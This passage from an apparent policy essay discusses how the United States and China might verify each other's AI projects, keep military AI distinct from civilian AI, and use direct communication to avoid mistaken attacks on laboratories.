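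Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI inspectors that would report only violations, an idea they call speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and they would still have to agree on what to forbid, which is the problem MIRI raises.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, think AI is especially hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical. Inspections would therefore expose a great deal, from training data to how armed forces use AI. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. That could prevent some false alarms about systems already in use, but it would do little about an unreleased research model, which has no particular use yet.

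Some efforts to make an attack harder would also make a mistaken one more likely. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to hide, scatter and harden its own. Hidden sites are difficult to destroy, but they look suspicious when somebody finds them. Wildeford and Delaney describe a riskier strategy, in which the United States would make its progress hard to judge and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. A rival with no other information might put far too much weight on a single stolen document.

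Direct communication is the easiest remedy and reveals the least secret information, provided the two sides start before either has anything to accuse the other of. Officials could explain in general terms what kind of project would alarm them, and ask about things both sides can see, such as a large stockpile of chips. Talking becomes much harder after one government has stolen a file from the other side's laboratory, because a question about a specific detail, such as a model's score of 70 percent, would reveal to the laboratory which file had leaked.
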